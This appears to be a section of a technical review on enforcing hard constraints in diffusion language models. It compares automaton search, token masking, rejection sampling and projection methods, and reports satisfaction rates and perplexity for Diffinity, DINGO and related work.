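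### Choosing the best permitted sequence

When a rule involves several tokens, the software has to choose them together. Suppose the first position gives "ca" a probability of 0.6 and "do" 0.4, the second position offers three tokens, and the user has banned "cat":

| First token | "t" (0.7) | "g" (0.2) | "r" (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ca" (0.6) | banned | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| "do" (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

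Ordinary rounding produces "cat". Banning "t" as the second token gives "cag". The best permitted sequence is "dot", which changes the first token and keeps the second.

For longer texts, an automaton keeps the search short. Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, applied this idea to masked diffusion models. Let $W_i(q)$ be the probability of the best sequence of $i$ tokens that takes the automaton to state $q$. Then

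$$W_{i+1}(q) = \max_{q',\,w:\ \delta(q',w)=q}\ W_i(q')\; p(w \text{ at position } i+1).$$

The program also records which token and which earlier state produced each maximum. After the last position, it picks the best permitted final state and follows the records back to the start. The calculation resembles the one for the acceptance probability, but takes a maximum instead of a sum.

In the example with `c(a|u)t`, the final token probabilities give "cut" 0.175 and "cat" 0.105, so the search chooses "cut". If the user forbids "cut", the program merges the pattern and the ban into one automaton that accepts only texts meeting both. No accepted path spells "cut", so its probability is exactly zero, and the decoder writes "cat", the only text still accepted.

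Every text this search produces complies if the decoder must end in an accepting state and the automaton accepts at least one text of the required length. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so such a text always has a path with nonzero probability. The program should add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds very small products to zero. For example, 64 tokens with a probability of one in a million each have a product of $10^{-384}$, which is small enough to be rounded to zero.

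A continuous model needs only one such search, after the last denoising step. Suresh and colleagues ran theirs at every step of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, and the average time per JSON record rose only from 6.37 to 6.43 seconds.

Diffinity already has the automaton and the token probabilities that the search requires. But Kim and colleagues choose the most probable token at each position separately, so a text can fail to match its pattern even after hundreds of guided steps. Searching instead for the most probable sequence that the automaton accepts would raise Diffinity's JSON satisfaction rate from 68.4% to 100%, provided each schema has at least one accepted 64-token text. It is unclear how well the repaired texts, nearly a third of the total, would read.

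The best sequence is always the same for given probabilities, so for more variety Dang and Ermon draw an accepted sequence at random. Their program works backward from the end to compute the total probability of finishing correctly from each state. It then draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities among accepted texts. The method requires a separate token distribution for each position, which the continuous models described in *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) produce at the end. Using the method with these models appears to be untested.

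### Avoiding a violation and completing a requirement

A text that must not contain "cut" complies until the word appears, even if the text is empty. A text that must contain two given words, or a whole JSON record, does not comply until it has finished them. A decoder can follow the first kind of rule perfectly and the second poorly, as the table shows for two baselines from the Diffinity paper, GPT-2 Large with token masking and LLaDA with DINGO. Perplexity and fluency cover only the samples that comply.

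| Kind of pattern | GPT-2 Large, satisfaction (%) | LLaDA with DINGO, satisfaction (%) | LLaDA with DINGO, perplexity | LLaDA with DINGO, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 77.0 | 63.3 | – | – |
| Prefix | 43.5 | 100.0 | 170.1 | 3.8 |
| Suffix | 17.5 | 100.0 | 219.2 | 3.4 |
| Appearance | 3.2 | 99.8 | 252.5 | 3.8 |
| Between-n | 0.5 | 100.0 | 253.7 | 3.7 |
| Between, unbounded | 3.5 | 95.5 | 234.5 | 3.6 |
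| Word length | 89.5 | 100.0 | 217.7 | 4.0 |

Token masking removes every token after which no continuation could match the pattern. If two words must appear somewhere, masking removes almost no tokens, because the words can always come later. GPT-2 therefore generated text with almost no constraint until it reached its length limit, and only 3.2% of its samples contained both words. Requiring a word at a fixed position did not solve the problem. If "cat" must be the second word but has a low probability after the first, GPT-2 may keep adding letters to the first word until it runs out of tokens. Kim and colleagues call this the "infinite repetition trap".

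A mask could also count the remaining tokens and remove any token that would leave too little space for the required words. Every text would then comply, provided a compliant text of that length exists. But the required words might not appear until the mask forced them in, so a fluent passage could end with "to and". Guidance handles this better because it adjusts the text to fit the required words while all of it can still change.

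DINGO also does not guarantee a complete output. Suresh and colleagues prove that the output is a valid prefix, meaning that some continuation would complete it. They chose this weaker condition because some diffusion models write in blocks, and the next block may complete an unfinished one. If no valid prefix of the right length exists, DINGO returns nothing. In their own JSON test, which used a single block of 128 tokens, all four models produced complete records that matched the schema in 100% of cases.

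The 63.3% in the Diffinity paper is much lower, and the paper doesn't explain why. The cause is probably unfinished records. The test used only 64 tokens and allowed any text before the record, so a valid prefix might contain none of the record. Every schema can be satisfied, since LLaDA with DINGO succeeded on each of the 70 at least once in ten attempts.

But the prefix rule is just as weak for two required words, and the satisfaction rate for those was 99.8%, so Kim and colleagues may have required a completed match at the end. If LLaDA also wrote in several blocks, the last block could have been too short for a whole record but long enough for two words, which would explain both results. Running the test in a single block would help settle the question.

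A banned word can be split across two blocks, with the token "ca" ending one and "t" beginning the next. DINGO would catch this because it starts each block from the automaton state in which the previous one ended. A hard check for Sigma, which writes 32 tokens at a time, would have to do the same.

### What hard decoding does to the text

LLaDA's average perplexity was 23.9 without constraints and 222.8 with DINGO on the language patterns. Its fluency with DINGO was about 4 out of 100, compared with 35.8 for Diffinity, although LLaDA is a much stronger model than Plaid. Generating text without constraints is easier, but that can hardly account for a ninefold increase in perplexity. A likely reason is that DINGO multiplies separate token probabilities at every step. Early in generation, these probabilities carry little information about which words belong together, and a masked model keeps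 some of the tokens it selects at that stage.

Other tests show that hard decoding need not ruin the text. When Dang and Ermon constrained Dream's function calls to the correct format, its accuracy on one set of realistic requests rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. With random sampling instead of the most probable choices, it rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. The prompts in this test describe the available functions, so the model already tends toward a suitable answer and the automaton mostly corrects its format. In a continuous model, guidance might play a similar role by bringing the latent close to a compliant text before the hard step. If so, one search at the end should do less harm than imposing the constraint without guidance.

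Output can have the correct form and still have the wrong content. On database queries, the same method raised Dream's compliance from 72.2% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%.

A hard rule that is narrower than the real requirement can greatly reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested the diffusion model DiffusionGemma on function calls whose fields may come in any order. Accuracy was 37.27% when the decoder forced a fixed order and 81.56% when it allowed every valid order.

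### Checking the finished text and starting again

Rejection sampling does not change the generator. A program checks each finished text, returns it if it complies, and otherwise generates another. If each attempt complies with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts is $1/p$.

| Method and task | Satisfaction rate | Expected attempts | Attempts for a 99% chance of success |
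|---|---|---|---|
| Diffinity, JSON | 68.4% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Best trained classifier, language patterns | 2.27% | 44 | 201 |

Even unguided Plaid takes 33.3 seconds per text on the hardware Kim and colleagues used, so 44 attempts in a row would take at least 24 minutes. The classifiers produced no compliant JSON, so rejection sampling might never finish on that task.

Diffinity needed about 1.3 attempts on average for the 64 schemas it could meet, but a user with one of the other six could wait indefinitely. The average of 1.5 attempts would hold if every schema were equally hard.

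The software therefore needs a limit on attempts, and the guarantee depends on what it does at that limit. Suppose it allows ten attempts, each with a 68.4% chance of following the rule, and then returns the last text regardless. About one request in 100,000 would get a text that breaks the rule. The probability is zero only if the system can return nothing, or a fixed text that someone has approved beforehand. A refusal is harmless when the rule is a ban, but a user who needs a data record would still not have one.

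Rejection exactly preserves the relative probabilities of compliant texts, so a text that was twice as likely as another before the check remains twice as likely afterward. Applied to unguided Plaid, rejection would sample from the same conditional distribution as the exact h-transform, but it would take impractically long for a rare format. Dang and Ermon consider rejection over the whole process infeasible for this reason. Guidance makes rejection practical but introduces its own biases.

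Rejection also works for any rule that a program can check, including nested formats that no practical automaton can represent. Masked diffusion models can run such checks before the text is finished. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) does this for JSON and C++. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) explains that the decoder accepts a proposed token only if at least one text fits both the grammar and the tokens chosen so far. A continuous model has no chosen tokens until rounding, so its check has to wait for the finished text.

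### When the check is itself a judgment

When the rule concerns a parse tree, rejection removes only the texts that the parser believes to be wrong.

Suppose 90% of guided texts have the target tree, and the parser accepts 95% of these and 10% of the others. Checking then cuts the share of wrong trees from 10% of all texts to 1.2% of accepted texts, but more attempts won't lower it further. If the parser shares weaknesses with the one that steered the text, it might accept half of the wrong trees, and 5.5% of the accepted texts would then be wrong. If no error is acceptable, a person has to read the texts.

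The same limit applies to any rule about meaning or tone. A classifier can enforce that its own toxicity score stays below 0.25, but this doesn't guarantee that the text is not toxic.

### Moving the latent into a permitted region

The simplest way to restrict the latent is to hold some positions fixed, as PlaidQ does with its prompt. If several words are allowed at a position, the sampler can draw one first and keep it fixed throughout. *Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion* (2026) develops this for discrete models. Fixing positions guarantees that the required words appear, and the sampler generates the rest of the text around them. But fixed positions can't express a rule such as "at least 10 ocean-related words", an example from *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026).

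Projection is a more general method that replaces the latent after a denoising step with the nearest point in the permitted set. In the one-dimensional example with the forbidden word above 0, a latent at 0.3 moves to just below 0. If the next step only added noise, the latent would have an almost even chance of crossing back. Projection therefore guarantees that the word stays out only if it comes after the last noise is added. At that point, masking gives the same guarantee for a single token and is much simpler. Projecting earlier is useful because the other words can still adapt.

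*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) describes a close precedent for text, though not in a diffusion model. Its sampler updates a sequence of word vectors by gradient steps and moves each vector to the nearest embedding in the table after every step. Diffusion-LM's clamping does much the same. A developer could delete the forbidden embeddings from the table before clamping. Since Diffusion-LM adds no noise in its last step, the final vectors would then all be permitted embeddings. Excluding the same tokens at the rounding step would set their probability to zero. This variant also seems to be untested.

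Projection is harder in Plaid because a full network does the rounding and the permitted region at one position depends on all the other positions. Image models that work on compressed latents have a similar problem. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) measures the violation in the decoded image and adjusts the latent along the gradient through the decoder. According to *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026), the decoder distorts the boundary of the constraint, so the gradient direction is only approximately right.

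The main results on text come from *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, which projects the token probabilities of a discrete model. At each step, it looks for the distribution closest to the model's own whose most probable tokens form a compliant text:

$$\min_{y}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x_t' \,\|\, y) \quad \text{such that } \arg\max(y) \in C.$$

Here $x_t'$ holds the model's probabilities and $C$ is the set of compliant texts. If a position has "cheap" at 0.7 and "good" at 0.3, and "cheap" is forbidden, the projection moves both to about 0.5, with "good" just ahead. This excludes "cheap" only if the software picks the most probable token. If it sampled from these probabilities instead, it would write "cheap" almost half the time.

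The program finds $y$ by taking gradient steps with a penalty for violations, and raises the penalty each round. In one test, the toxicity scores of 1,000 continuations of toxic prompts had to stay below 0.25. Projection reduced the share above the threshold from 32.1% to zero, but raised average perplexity from 46.7 to 61.6. When certain words had to appear at set positions, such as "mankind" third from last, violations fell from 97.5% to zero, and perplexity rose from 21.9 to 26.6. In a separate letter-counting test, violations fell from 54.5% to zero, and perplexity rose from 16.9 to 17.9.

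These zeros are measurements. With 1,000 texts and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.3%. The paper's theorem requires a sufficiently regular set $C$ and small steps, and it bounds the distance $D$ to the set after each step by

$$D_{\text{new}} \le (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{old}} + \alpha^2 G^2,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the step size and $G$ limits the size of the model's gradient. With constant $\alpha$, repeating the bound leads to $\alpha G^2$, which is small but not zero. Suresh and colleagues make a related objection, that the method doesn't guarantee convergence to the constraint. A final check on the decoded text would close this gap for any rule that a program can verify.

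Projection can also disturb generation. *Integration Matters* (2026), which is not about text, warns that repeatedly projecting noisy states can distort the path by which the model removes noise. In a test on molecules, the same model produced 353 chemically valid molecules with projection at the strictest threshold and 895 without projection.

### Combining guidance with a hard check

For a rule that an automaton can express, guidance combines well with the search for the best accepted sequence, since both use the same automaton. The search may return a sequence far less probable than the one ordinary rounding would choose. In the `c(a|u)t` example, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.105 to 0.175, or 0.6. The software could treat a very low ratio as a sign of damaged text and start again. A separate check of the final string is still useful after the search because it catches programming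 errors and any changes that later formatting makes.

| Step | Tests in continuous diffusion language models |
|---|---|
| 1. Put everything required and forbidden into one automaton, and align it with the tokenizer. | Kim and colleagues did this for 180 patterns, but did not test bans on their own. |
| 2. Confirm that the automaton accepts a text of the length the model writes. | None needed, since this is an exact calculation on the automaton. |
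| 3. Add the gradient of the acceptance probability at every denoising step. | Tested in Plaid. |
| 4. After the last step, choose the most probable accepted sequence instead of rounding each position separately. | Apparently untested. The evidence comes from masked diffusion models. |
| 5. Check the final string with a separate program. | Kim and colleagues checked outputs to measure success, not to block failures. |
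| 6. If the check fails, try again up to a fixed limit, then return nothing or an approved text. | Apparently untested as a system. The expected number of attempts follows from measured satisfaction rates. |
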